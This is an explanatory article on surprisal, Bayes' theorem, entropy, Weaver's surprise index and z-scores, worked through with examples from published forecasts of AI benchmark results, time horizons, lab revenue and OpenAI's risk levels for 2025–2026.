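# Surprisal, Bayesian surprise and divergence measures for AI release outcomes

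## Outcomes, hypotheses and Bayes' theorem

Surprisal, the z-score and Bayesian surprise are three ways to measure how unexpected an outcome was, given a forecast. Statisticians and neuroscientists use them on many kinds of data. They also suit AI releases, because people now publish numerical forecasts of what the next system will score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or when a system will first manage some task. The three measures can give very different readings for the same release. In particular, a result that almost everybody thought very improbable may barely change a sensible forecaster's view of AI. It takes some probability theory to tell whether such a small change is reasonable or stubborn.

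*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise and begins with an example about the weather. Someone who trusted a forecast of sunshine opens the curtains and sees snow in the street. They may be surprised because their expectation was wrong, or because the snow is a reason to trust the weather forecast less from now on. They can see the snow but not how reliable the forecast is, and one snowy morning is only indirect evidence of its reliability.

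### What a release can disturb

An *outcome* is the observed result of a release: a score, a date, or a yes/no event. The *forecast distribution* is the probabilities that a forecaster gave in advance to each possible outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has examples of each kind, collected from a standing panel in April and May 2026. For a score, the median expert expected the longest "80% time horizon" of any AI model to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. This horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes four times out of five. For a date, the median expert gave even odds that a model would handle eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2030. For a yes/no event, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general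 intelligence exists.

The record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey questions went out. On May 8, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Any panelist who had forecast a lower figure for December now had to raise that forecast. Whether they should also forecast an earlier date for general intelligence is harder to decide, because it depends on what they think a time horizon indicates.

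That harder question is about a *hypothesis*, a claim about the world behind the outcome, such as "AI progress is fast" or "machines will match human researchers by 2035". Benchmarks don't directly show whether a hypothesis is true. People can also agree about outcomes and disagree about hypotheses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found this when it reviewed a survey of 421 people who had forecast the AI results of 2025. Their median forecasts were close on some benchmarks (40% against an actual 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems) and poor on others (62% against 82% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks). But respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the year about as well as those who expected it later. One reason is that people with long timelines don't necessarily expect scores to rise slowly.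 Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several more decades, disagrees with forecasters who have short timelines largely about how much benchmarks mean, and a year of scores can do little to settle that disagreement.

### From hypotheses to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, fast progress and slow progress. Her *prior* probabilities, which she holds before she knows the outcome, are 80% for fast progress and 20% for slow progress. A company is about to release a new flagship model, and the outcome is whether it passes a fixed mark on some benchmark. She thinks the model has a 97.5% chance of passing if progress is fast and an 80% chance if progress is slow.

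Those last two numbers are *likelihoods*. A likelihood is the probability of the outcome assuming a hypothesis is true, and it is easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis given the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American deaths in 2000. That year, 57% of the Americans who died were 75 or older, while 8.2% of Americans aged 75 or older died.

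Forecasters sometimes state likelihoods for AI directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Their median probability of this happening by 2030 was 0.08% given slow AI progress and 1% given rapid progress.

The forecaster's probability for the outcome itself is the average of her likelihoods, weighted by her priors:

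0.80 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.78 + 0.16 = 0.94

So she announces a 94% chance that the model passes and a 6% chance that it fails. The sum is easier to follow as a count. Imagine 1,000 situations like hers, divided as her probabilities imply:

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Slow progress | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

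Her forecast distribution is the bottom row, and her prior is the right-hand column. The four cells in the middle determine what she should believe after the release, and somebody who hears only "94%" can't work out their values.

### Updating on the result

If the model fails, only the 60 situations in the second column are still possible, and progress is fast in 20 of them. Her probability for fast progress drops from 80% to 20/60, or 33%. This is her *posterior* probability, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for calculating it. If the model passes instead, 940 situations remain, progress is fast in 780 of them, and her posterior is 83%.

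The theorem is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the outcome was under one hypothesis than under the other. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A failure had a probability of 2.5% under fast progress and 20% under slow progress, so the likelihood ratio is 1/8. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 by 1/8 gives odds of 1/2 for fast progress, or a probability of 33%, as before. For a pass, the ratio is 0.975/0.80, about 1.22, which raises the odds from 4 to 4.875 and gives fast progress a probability of 83%.

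The overall 6% appears nowhere in this calculation, which is the main attraction of the odds form and also gives a first answer to the puzzle about surprising results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence affects the comparison of hypotheses only through the likelihood ratios. If the forecaster had thought a failure 6% likely under both hypotheses, she would have announced the same 94%, and a failure would have surprised her just as much. But the 60 failures would then divide into 48 with fast progress and 12 with slow progress, so her belief in fast progress would stay at 48 out of 60, or 80%.

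Ratios from separate results multiply if the results are independent given each hypothesis. A second failure of the same kind, from an unrelated company, would take her odds from 1/2 to 1/16, a probability of about 6%. Two benchmark scores from one model are seldom independent in this way. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks were quite correlated, perhaps because a single underlying capability drives them all, so a forecaster who multiplies their ratios counts much of the same evidence twice. The posterior also depends on which hypotheses are listed. If the list omits the possibility that progress is fast but this company botched its training run, the calculation cannot assign that possibility any probability.

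### Bits

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2 the unit is the *bit*, and one bit is a factor of two. Odds of 4 to 1 are +2 bits, because 4 is 2². The likelihood ratio of 1/8 is −3 bits. Adding them gives −1 bit, or odds of 1 to 2. A pass would have added only 0.29 bits.

According to Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*, convenience is a less important reason for using logarithms than the better grasp they give of how strong a piece of evidence is. Three bits of evidence against a hypothesis divide anyone's odds by eight, but the change in probability depends on where the person started. The failure that takes this forecaster from 80% to 33% would take a colleague who began at 99.9% only to 99.2%. The colleague has taken the same evidence into account, but dividing odds of 999 to 1 by eight still leaves about 125 to 1.

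### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the release the forecaster can already work out both of her possible posteriors, 83% after a pass and 33% after a failure. If she averages them, weighting each by the probability that she will end up there, she gets back her prior:

0.94 × 0.830 + 0.06 × 0.333 = 0.78 + 0.02 = 0.80

The prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. Here, the average puts the 780 and the 20 fast-progress situations back together. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who described in 1631 how judges condemned witches. The judges considered a prisoner guilty whether or not she showed fear, since they expected witches to put on a bold front. A commentator breaks the rule in the same way if he would treat a strong release as evidence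 of fast progress and a weak one as evidence that the companies are hiding their best systems.

The rule allows her to be 94% sure that her belief in fast progress will rise, but she cannot expect it to rise on average. The probable small gain has to balance the improbable large loss. A pass adds 3 percentage points and a failure removes 47, and each change multiplied by its probability comes to 2.8 points.

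A result expected with near certainty can therefore change a belief by only a few percentage points, whatever the likelihoods are. A pass removes only 60 of the 1,000 situations. If all 60 were slow-progress situations, fast progress would hold in 800 of the remaining 940, or 85%. If all 60 were fast-progress situations, it would hold in 740, or 79%. Her belief in fast progress after a pass must lie between those limits. After a failure it could lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on how the 60 divide. An expected result can still rule out a hypothesis that started at 1%, since that is a change of only one percentage point.

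If we read the catastrophe forecasts of 1% and 0.08% as one person's likelihoods, a catastrophe by 2030 would multiply the odds of rapid progress by 12.5. If no catastrophe happened, as nearly everybody expects, the log odds would shift by only about a hundredth of a bit.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found the same pattern when it asked forecasters how they would respond to possible future results. The hypothesis was that AI progress would run at three times its 2018–2024 pace for some two-year period before 2029. Eight AI forecasting experts gave it a median probability of 20%, and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%. Both groups said that a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, would give them little information, since many of them already expected it by 2027.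 If AI systems outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%.

Conservation limits how probable that second result can have seemed. A single person who holds 8% now and would hold 18% after the result can assign it a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%, because otherwise the average of the posteriors would exceed the prior. (Group medians need not obey the rule exactly, and this was a small pilot.) The response to RE-Bench depended on more than whether participants expected the score. One participant objected that its tasks are shorter and easier than real research projects, which amounts to claiming that the likelihood ratio is close to one. On that view, even an unexpected score should not have changed anyone's forecast much.

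The experts' median barely changed on the news about month-long projects, from 20% to 20.5%. The same hypothetical outcome moved the other group's forecast by ten points, so a measure based only on the outcome and its forecast probability cannot show how much anyone learned from it. Modirshanechi and colleagues sort measures of surprise by whether they require the forecaster's single best guess, the probability of what happened, or the whole set of beliefs about the hypotheses. Surprisal measures how improbable the forecaster had thought the outcome was. The z-score measures how far a numerical outcome landed from the centre of the forecast, relative to the forecast's spread. Bayesian surprise measures how far the outcome moved the forecaster's beliefs about the hypotheses.

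## Surprisal: the log loss of the outcome

The *surprisal* of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to it:

surprisal = −log₂ p(outcome)

An outcome given a probability of 100% has a surprisal of 0 bits. An outcome given 50% has 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another, so 25% gives 2 bits, 1% gives 6.6 and 0.1% gives 10. For the forecaster who announced a 94% chance that a new model would pass its benchmark, a pass has a surprisal of 0.09 bits and a failure 4.06. People who score forecasts call the same number the *log loss*. It is infinite when an outcome given zero probability happens.

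### Why a logarithm

Surprisal uses a logarithm so that surprise adds up across independent results, whose probabilities multiply, as likelihood ratios do. Plain probabilities would rank outcomes just as well. An additive measure of surprise must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), and if it must also grow as the probability shrinks, minus the logarithm is the only function that fits, up to the choice of base. Gundersen (2020) gives the same reason for the logarithm in *Entropy of the Gaussian*. Surprisals of related results also add up if the forecaster calculates the second from the probability she would have given it after learning the first.

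The logarithm also suits the scoring of forecasters, because a forecaster minimizes her expected log loss by announcing the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she announces 30%, her expected loss is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.88 bits. It would be 1.10 bits if she announced 10%, and 1 bit if she announced 50%. Under some other scores, she would do better to announce a different probability. If her loss were 1 minus the probability she gave to what happened, her expected loss from announcing q would be 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q, and her best announcement would be 0%.

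Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting their true beliefs, and *local* if it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. According to Strimmer Lab's *Entropy and KL information*, the log score is the only one that is both. (This requires at least three possible outcomes, since with two the probability of one fixes the other.) The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, is proper but not local. Suppose two forecasters both gave 50% to the outcome that happened, but one split the rest evenly between two other outcomes and the other put it all on one of them. Each has a log loss of 1 bit, but their Brier scores are 0.375 and 0.5. Locality is a drawback when forecasting benchmark scores and dates, because a forecaster who put most of her probability right beside the result gets no credit for being close.

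### The surprise a forecaster already expects

Before the release, a forecaster can work out how much surprisal to expect. She multiplies the surprisal of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

This average is the *entropy* of her forecast. For the 94% forecast it is 0.94 × 0.09 + 0.06 × 4.06, or 0.33 bits. On a yes/no question, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the forecast is 50%, and it falls to zero at 0% and 100%. QuantEcon's *Etymology of Entropy* likewise describes a fair coin as the most unpredictable.

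A surprisal means little without the forecast's entropy, which is the surprisal the forecaster expected on average. Every roll of a fair eight-sided die has a surprisal of 3 bits, exactly as expected. A yes/no event with a forecast of 12.5% also has a surprisal of 3 bits if it happens, but the forecaster expected only 0.54 bits. If her probabilities are accurate, her surprisals will match her entropies on average over many forecasts. If her surprisals keep averaging higher, she has been too confident.

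### OpenAI's risk levels in 2025

The survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI reviewed has some yes/no questions on which to try this. AI Digest, a site of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and respondents could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who took part, lists the questions on the blog Planned Obsolescence: five about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about public concern. The group forecast on each question was the median of the individual answers. This median combines forecasts made with different information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in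 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard had answered after that announcement.

The risk questions used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023, under which the company graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report a model at the next level up by the end of 2025, judged before any safety measures. In three of the areas, Epoch AI counts the answer as yes:

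| Risk area | Rise in level | Median forecast | Surprisal (bits) | Expected surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Total | | | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The fourth area, persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so there is no outcome from which to calculate surprisal.

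The total of 3.1 bits is 0.3 bits more than the group should have expected, which is unremarkable. Three yes/no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and three rises was the fourth most likely under the group's probabilities. The total could have ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 bits.

Answering 50% every time would have scored exactly 3 bits whatever happened, so the group did very slightly worse than that. It did better by 0.26 bits on cybersecurity and 0.38 on autonomy, but worse by 0.74 on the chemical and biological question. A median of 32% on that question, instead of 30%, would have erased the difference, so the result is weak evidence about the skill of the 421 people.

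The reasons people gave for the low forecast are more informative. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued the first was unlikely, and it thinks they were right. They also didn't expect models to give novices meaningful help, but they were wrong about that.

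The figure also depends on how that question is resolved. When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, it changed how it tracked biological and chemical risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as "ambiguous". Epoch AI's later table lists it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition. Without that question, the group's total is 1.4 bits, against 1.9 expected and 2 for the coin, which makes the forecasters look somewhat better than chance.

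Adding the three surprisals assumes that the answers were independent, which is doubtful when one company grades its own models in all three areas. Multiplying the medians gives an 11.7% chance that all three levels would rise. If the levels tend to rise together, the true probability is higher, up to 30%, the probability of the least likely rise. At 30%, the joint surprisal would be 1.74 bits instead of 3.1. Both values are consistent with the separate medians.

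Surprisal depends on the forecast as well as the event. The forecasting site Metaculus hosted the same chemical and biological question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), where nine forecasters put the probability of a yes at 40%. Given that forecast, a yes would have a surprisal of 1.32 bits.

### Improbable and surprising

Every sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576 and a surprisal of 20 bits, yet an ordinary mix of heads and tails surprises nobody. Comparing surprisal with entropy explains the lack of surprise, because the entropy of 20 tosses is also 20 bits. But the comparison gives the same result for 20 heads in a row, which would astonish most people.

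One response is to change the description of the outcome. The philosopher Marc Lange (2008), answering a reader's question about this puzzle on the website AskPhilosophers, pointed out that 20 heads is much less likely than 10 heads and 10 tails, because many more sequences produce an even split. If the outcome is the number of heads, 10 has a probability of 17.6% and a surprisal of 2.5 bits. Twenty heads still has a surprisal of 20 bits, but the expected surprisal is now only 3.2 bits.

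Benchmarks have the same feature. Cybench has 40 tasks, and the exact list of tasks a model solves is usually very improbable. AI Digest asked only for the share solved, which is what people care about. Forecasters have to choose how to describe the outcome beforehand, because choosing afterwards can make almost any result look extraordinary.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, proposed a *surprise index* in 1948 to separate rare events from surprising ones. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula:

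surprise index = Σ pⱼ² / p(outcome)

The numerator is the probability an outcome has on average, so the index is how many times less probable the actual outcome was than that average. If N outcomes are equally likely, the numerator is N × 1/N² = 1/N and the index is 1, however large N is. If the outcome is the number of legs a randomly chosen person has, the index is about 1 for two legs and very large for any other number. If it is the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, the index is 0.7 for 10 heads and about 131,000 for 20.

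The logarithm of Weaver's index is the surprisal minus the collision entropy, −log₂ Σ pⱼ², so it is close to the comparison with ordinary entropy. Collision entropy averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas ordinary entropy averages the logarithms. Both methods give no excess surprise to any exact sequence of tosses, including 20 heads, and neither explains why the number of heads is a better description than the full sequence.

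Paul Horwich proposed in *Probability and Evidence* (1982, reissued in 2016) that an improbable result is surprising only if it also casts serious doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable. Typically, the result would have been likely under some rival view of the circumstances that seemed implausible at first. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, illustrates the idea with ten rolls of a die. A fair die produces the sequences 5555555555 and 1642346124 with the same probability, but only the first suggests that the die is loaded.

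Suppose the person tossing the coin gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has two heads and otherwise believes it is fair. Twenty heads is certain with a two-headed coin and has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576 with a fair one, so seeing it raises her probability that the coin has two heads from 0.1% to 99.9%. Under her whole forecast, 20 heads had slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, so its surprisal is only 10 bits. A jumbled sequence still has a surprisal of 20 bits, but it barely changes her view of the coin, because it only rules out a possibility she already thought very unlikely.

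Someone could invent a rival explanation for the jumble too, such as a device that forces the coin to land in exactly that order. Baras raises this problem using a magician who happens to like a particular sequence of dice rolls. For the coin, prior probabilities resolve it. If the tosser gives such devices a total probability of 1 in 1,000 and has no reason to favour any sequence, each of the million or so possible devices starts at about one in a billion. The jumble multiplies the odds of one device by about a million and rules out the rest, so her probability that some device is at work stays at 0.1%.

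Baras thinks this answer defeats the purpose of Horwich's account. If only rivals with a reasonable prior count, Bayes' theorem alone determines how far to revise a belief, and being striking is no longer a separate reason to believe that something has an explanation. That matters to philosophers who argue from striking facts to the existence of God or of many universes, but it needn't trouble a forecaster. Horwich himself doubted that surprising predictions give a theory especially strong support. The rival doesn't have to make the result likely to be useful to a forecaster. In one of Baras's examples, a result has a probability of only 0.5% if the background beliefs are false, but it still cuts confidence in them from 90% to 50%, because it was only one-ninth as probable if they were true.

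David Harker argues in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) that Horwich's definition of surprise misses important features of it. Baras reports the main counterexample, which Harker shares with George Schlesinger. If you had checked the die so thoroughly that you were sure it was fair, and it then landed on five ten times in a row, you would probably be more surprised than ever, even though no rival hypothesis was left. Baras replies that feeling surprised is different from having a reason to look for an explanation, and that if you are sure the die is fair, you should put the fives down to coincidence.

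Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, argue that surprise is fitting when a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person. Their example is a Tennessee couple who won a $533 million lottery at odds of 292 million to one, a surprisal of 28 bits. The win surprises the couple's friends but not strangers, who knew that somebody would win. A fact can be significant because it challenges one's beliefs, as in Horwich's account, or for personal, moral or aesthetic reasons. A run of heads from a coin known to be fair, for example, is surprising for its pattern. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, however, argues that such a run is not surprising.

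This is partly an argument about an emotion, which surprisal doesn't measure. The significance account does explain some reactions to AI releases. News that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is alarming because of what might follow from it, even though its surprisal is only 1.74 bits. A list of which Cybench tasks a model solved could have a surprisal of 20 bits or more and still be boring. But Horwich's test is the relevant one for deciding how far to change a belief about AI, and the likelihood ratio quantifies it.

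### Scores, bins and units

Scores and dates can take a continuous range of values, so the probability of a score of exactly 60 is zero unless "60" stands for a range, or bin, such as 59.5 to 60.5. The probability of a narrow bin is roughly the forecast's density at that point multiplied by the bin's width. Reporting to 0.1 point instead of 1 makes every bin ten times narrower and adds about log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to every surprisal.

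Suppose a forecast for a benchmark is a bell curve centred on 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company reports scores to the nearest whole point, a score of 60 has a surprisal of 4.6 bits and a score of 80 has 7.5. If it reports them to one decimal place, a score of 60.0 has a surprisal of 8.0 bits, so a score exactly at the centre of the forecast has a higher surprisal than a 20-point miss reported in whole points.

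Some software avoids bins by taking the negative logarithm of the density, but the density depends on the units. At the centre of this forecast it is about 0.04 per percentage point, or 4 if scores run from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, an outcome exactly at the centre has a log loss of −2 bits, which can't be interpreted as an amount of surprise because it is negative.

Changing from percentages to fractions shifts every outcome's surprisal by the same amount, but changing from hours to doublings, as people often do with time horizons, shifts it by an amount that depends on the outcome. The doubling from 2 to 4 hours covers two one-hour bins, while the doubling from 16 to 32 hours covers sixteen. The switch therefore lowers the surprisal of a result near 16 hours by 3 bits more than that of a result near 2 hours, so it can change which of two results has the higher surprisal.

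The simplest solution is to set the bins before the release and use the same ones for every forecaster. Totals are then comparable on that question, though not with a question that has finer bins. Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal also helps, because narrower bins add the same 3.3 bits to both. In the example, the surprisal is 0.7 bits below expectation for a score of 60 and 2.2 bits above for a score of 80, however many decimals the company reports. These differences do change when the outcome is measured in doublings instead of hours.

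Changing the bin width barely affects a comparison with a reference forecast, because the width cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. A reference that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100 gives each whole point 1%, or 6.6 bits. The bell curve beats it by 2.0 bits if the score is 60 and loses to it by 0.9 bits if the score is 80, and each margin stays the same to one decimal place when the bin width changes. A different reference would give different margins. The coin that scored 3 bits on OpenAI's risk levels was a reference of this kind.

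Another approach replaces the probability of the exact result with the probability of a result at least as far out, which statisticians call a P value. *Surprise!* (Cole, Edwards and Greenland, 2020) recommends converting P values into bits, called *S values*, to show how little information conventional statistics often supply. The usual 5% threshold for significance is only 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row. A score of 80 in the example has an S value of about 4.5 bits, and reporting the score to more decimal places hardly changes it. But S values are unsuitable for scoring forecasters, because a forecaster could keep them low by announcing a very wide forecast. Such a forecast would add several bits to her log loss whenever the result landed near the centre.

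## Z-scores: distance from the forecast in standard deviations

The *z-score* of a numerical outcome is its distance from the centre of the forecast, divided by the forecast's standard deviation:

z = (outcome − centre) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out a distribution is. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre. For the benchmark forecast centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a score of 80 has a z-score of 2 and a score of 55 has a z-score of −0.5. Unlike surprisal, these values stay the same whether the company reports whole points or decimals, and whether scores run from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1.

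### From a published interval to a z-score

Forecasters usually give an interval, such as a range they are 80% sure will contain the outcome, rather than a standard deviation. If the forecast distribution is normal and the interval leaves 10% on each side, the interval reaches 1.28 standard deviations above and below the centre, so dividing its width by 2.56 gives the standard deviation. The divisor is 3.29 for a 90% interval and 1.35 for a 50% interval. Mistaking an 80% interval for a 90% one makes every z-score 28% too large.

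Under a normal curve, each z-score corresponds to a percentile of the forecast and to a tail probability:

| z-score | Percentile of the forecast | Chance of a higher outcome | Chance of a miss at least this large in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 84 | 16% | 32% |
| 1.28 | 90 | 10% | 20% |
| 1.64 | 95 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 97.7 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 99.87 | 0.13% | 0.27% |

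### How the z-score relates to surprisal

The normal curve has a density of e^(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying by the width of the bin, w, gives the approximate probability of the outcome, and minus the natural logarithm of that is the surprisal:

surprisal = z²/2 + ln σ + 0.92 − ln w

Surprisal here is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Because z is squared, large misses add far more surprisal than small ones. Going from a z-score of 1 to 2 adds 2.2 bits, and going from 3 to 4 adds 5.0 bits.

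If the forecast is correct, z² is 1 on average, so the entropy is the same formula with 1/2 in place of z²/2. Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal leaves (z² − 1)/2 nats. So for a normal forecast, the size of the z-score determines exactly how far the surprisal was above or below what the forecaster expected. A z-score of 0 gives a surprisal 0.7 bits below expectation, and a z-score of 2 gives one 2.2 bits above.

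The z-score leaves out the ln σ term, which penalises wide forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both centre their forecasts on 60%, one with a standard deviation of 10 points and the other with 20, and the actual score is 65%. The second forecaster has the smaller z-score, 0.25 against 0.5, but the higher surprisal, 5.7 bits against 4.8. A forecaster could therefore keep every z-score near zero by announcing a very large standard deviation.

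For a miss of a given size, surprisal is lowest when the standard deviation equals that size, which makes the z-score 1 or −1. A long record of forecasts should therefore have an average z² close to 1. A much lower average suggests the forecasts were too wide, and a much higher one suggests they were too narrow or consistently off-centre.

### Choosing a scale

A z-score can change a great deal when a forecast is expressed in doublings instead of hours, although converting hours to minutes has no effect on it. A forecast in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows why. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon of any model (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

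This forecast is lopsided in hours but nearly symmetric in ratios. The upper end, 40 hours, is 16 above the median of 24, while the lower end, 15, is only 9 below it, but 40 is 1.67 times 24 and 24 is 1.6 times 15. A normal curve in hours, fitted to the width of the interval, would have a standard deviation of 14.9 hours. It would give a 5% chance of a negative time horizon and a 10% chance of one below five hours, although a record can't fall. A normal curve in doublings has a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings and gives only a 0.4% chance of a time horizon below five hours.

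By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Against the January forecast, 100 hours has a z-score of 5.1 in hours (a chance of about 1 in 6 million) and 2.4 in doublings (about 1 in 140). Only the second is a believable description of what Cotra thought in January.

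Revenue also grows by multiplication, so a logarithmic scale suits it. If a forecaster gives a median of $16 billion and an 80% interval from $8 billion to $32 billion, an outcome of $30.4 billion is inside the interval. Its z-score is 1.5 when calculated in dollars, which would normally mean that it fell outside the interval, but 1.2 when calculated in doublings, which is consistent with an outcome inside it.

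Percentages are bounded at 0 and 100, so they are usually converted to *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. Raising a model's score from 50% to 59% correct removes less than a fifth of its failures, while raising it from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths. On the log-odds scale, the second improvement is more than six times as large.

The two scales fit together in the way METR measures time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

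log-odds of success = α − β log₂(task length)

If β is the same for every model, each doubling of the time horizon raises the log-odds of success on every task by β. So if horizons double steadily, the log-odds of a score rise steadily, at least on a benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard.

Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks, shows how much the scale matters for a percentage. The median forecast for 2025 was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster with that median had an 80% interval of 45% to 79%:

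| | Percentage points | Log-odds (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the interval | 34 | 1.53 |
| Standard deviation | 13.3 | 0.60 |
| Outcome minus median | 20 | 1.03 |
| Z-score | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Chance of a higher outcome | 6.6% | 4.2% |

The difference is modest here because the scores are not close to 100%. Part of the difference comes from the interval, which is symmetrical in percentage points but not in log-odds. If the forecaster uses only the upper half of the interval, from 62% to 79%, the log-odds z-score is 1.6.

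The log-odds formula sets the maximum score at 100%, but on some benchmarks the highest achievable score is lower. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, are faulty. The median forecast for 2025 was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, a miss of 0.55 in log-odds. If the odds are calculated relative to a ceiling of 95%, the miss becomes 0.78. With a ceiling of 90%, it becomes 1.60. When scores are near the ceiling, the z-score can therefore depend more on a guess about how many questions are faulty than on the model's performance.

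Even on a log scale, equal distances don't necessarily represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of task length. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

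The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a broader objection, that benchmarks may only rank models. A higher score suggests a better model, but a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. If so, a z-score can still describe how a score compared with its forecast, but it shouldn't be used to measure how far AI's abilities exceeded expectations. The outcome's percentile in the forecast avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on order. A result at the 95th percentile stays there whether the forecaster works in hours, doublings or any other scale that preserves the order.

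### The numerical forecasts for 2025

In the survey, 421 people forecast the AI results of 2025, which included seven numerical questions. Respondents could add their own 80% intervals, and 111 to 149 people gave usable ones on each question. The last column of the table shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome. The starting values include results from OpenAI's o3 model.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Individual 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
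|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
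| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its review, so the share of intervals on that row may be based on the old figure. RE-Bench is scored on a scale where 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is a human expert's, not in percentages. Some respondents forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

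Across the seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents intended. This is only mild evidence of good judgement, because the hundreds of intervals were all tested against the same seven outcomes. The Cybench outcome fell outside 30% of the intervals, compared with about 23% across all the questions. An outcome outside an 80% interval has a z-score above 1.28 or below −1.28, so the miss was at least that large for 30% of the people who gave intervals. The invented forecaster whose interval stopped at 79% would be among them.

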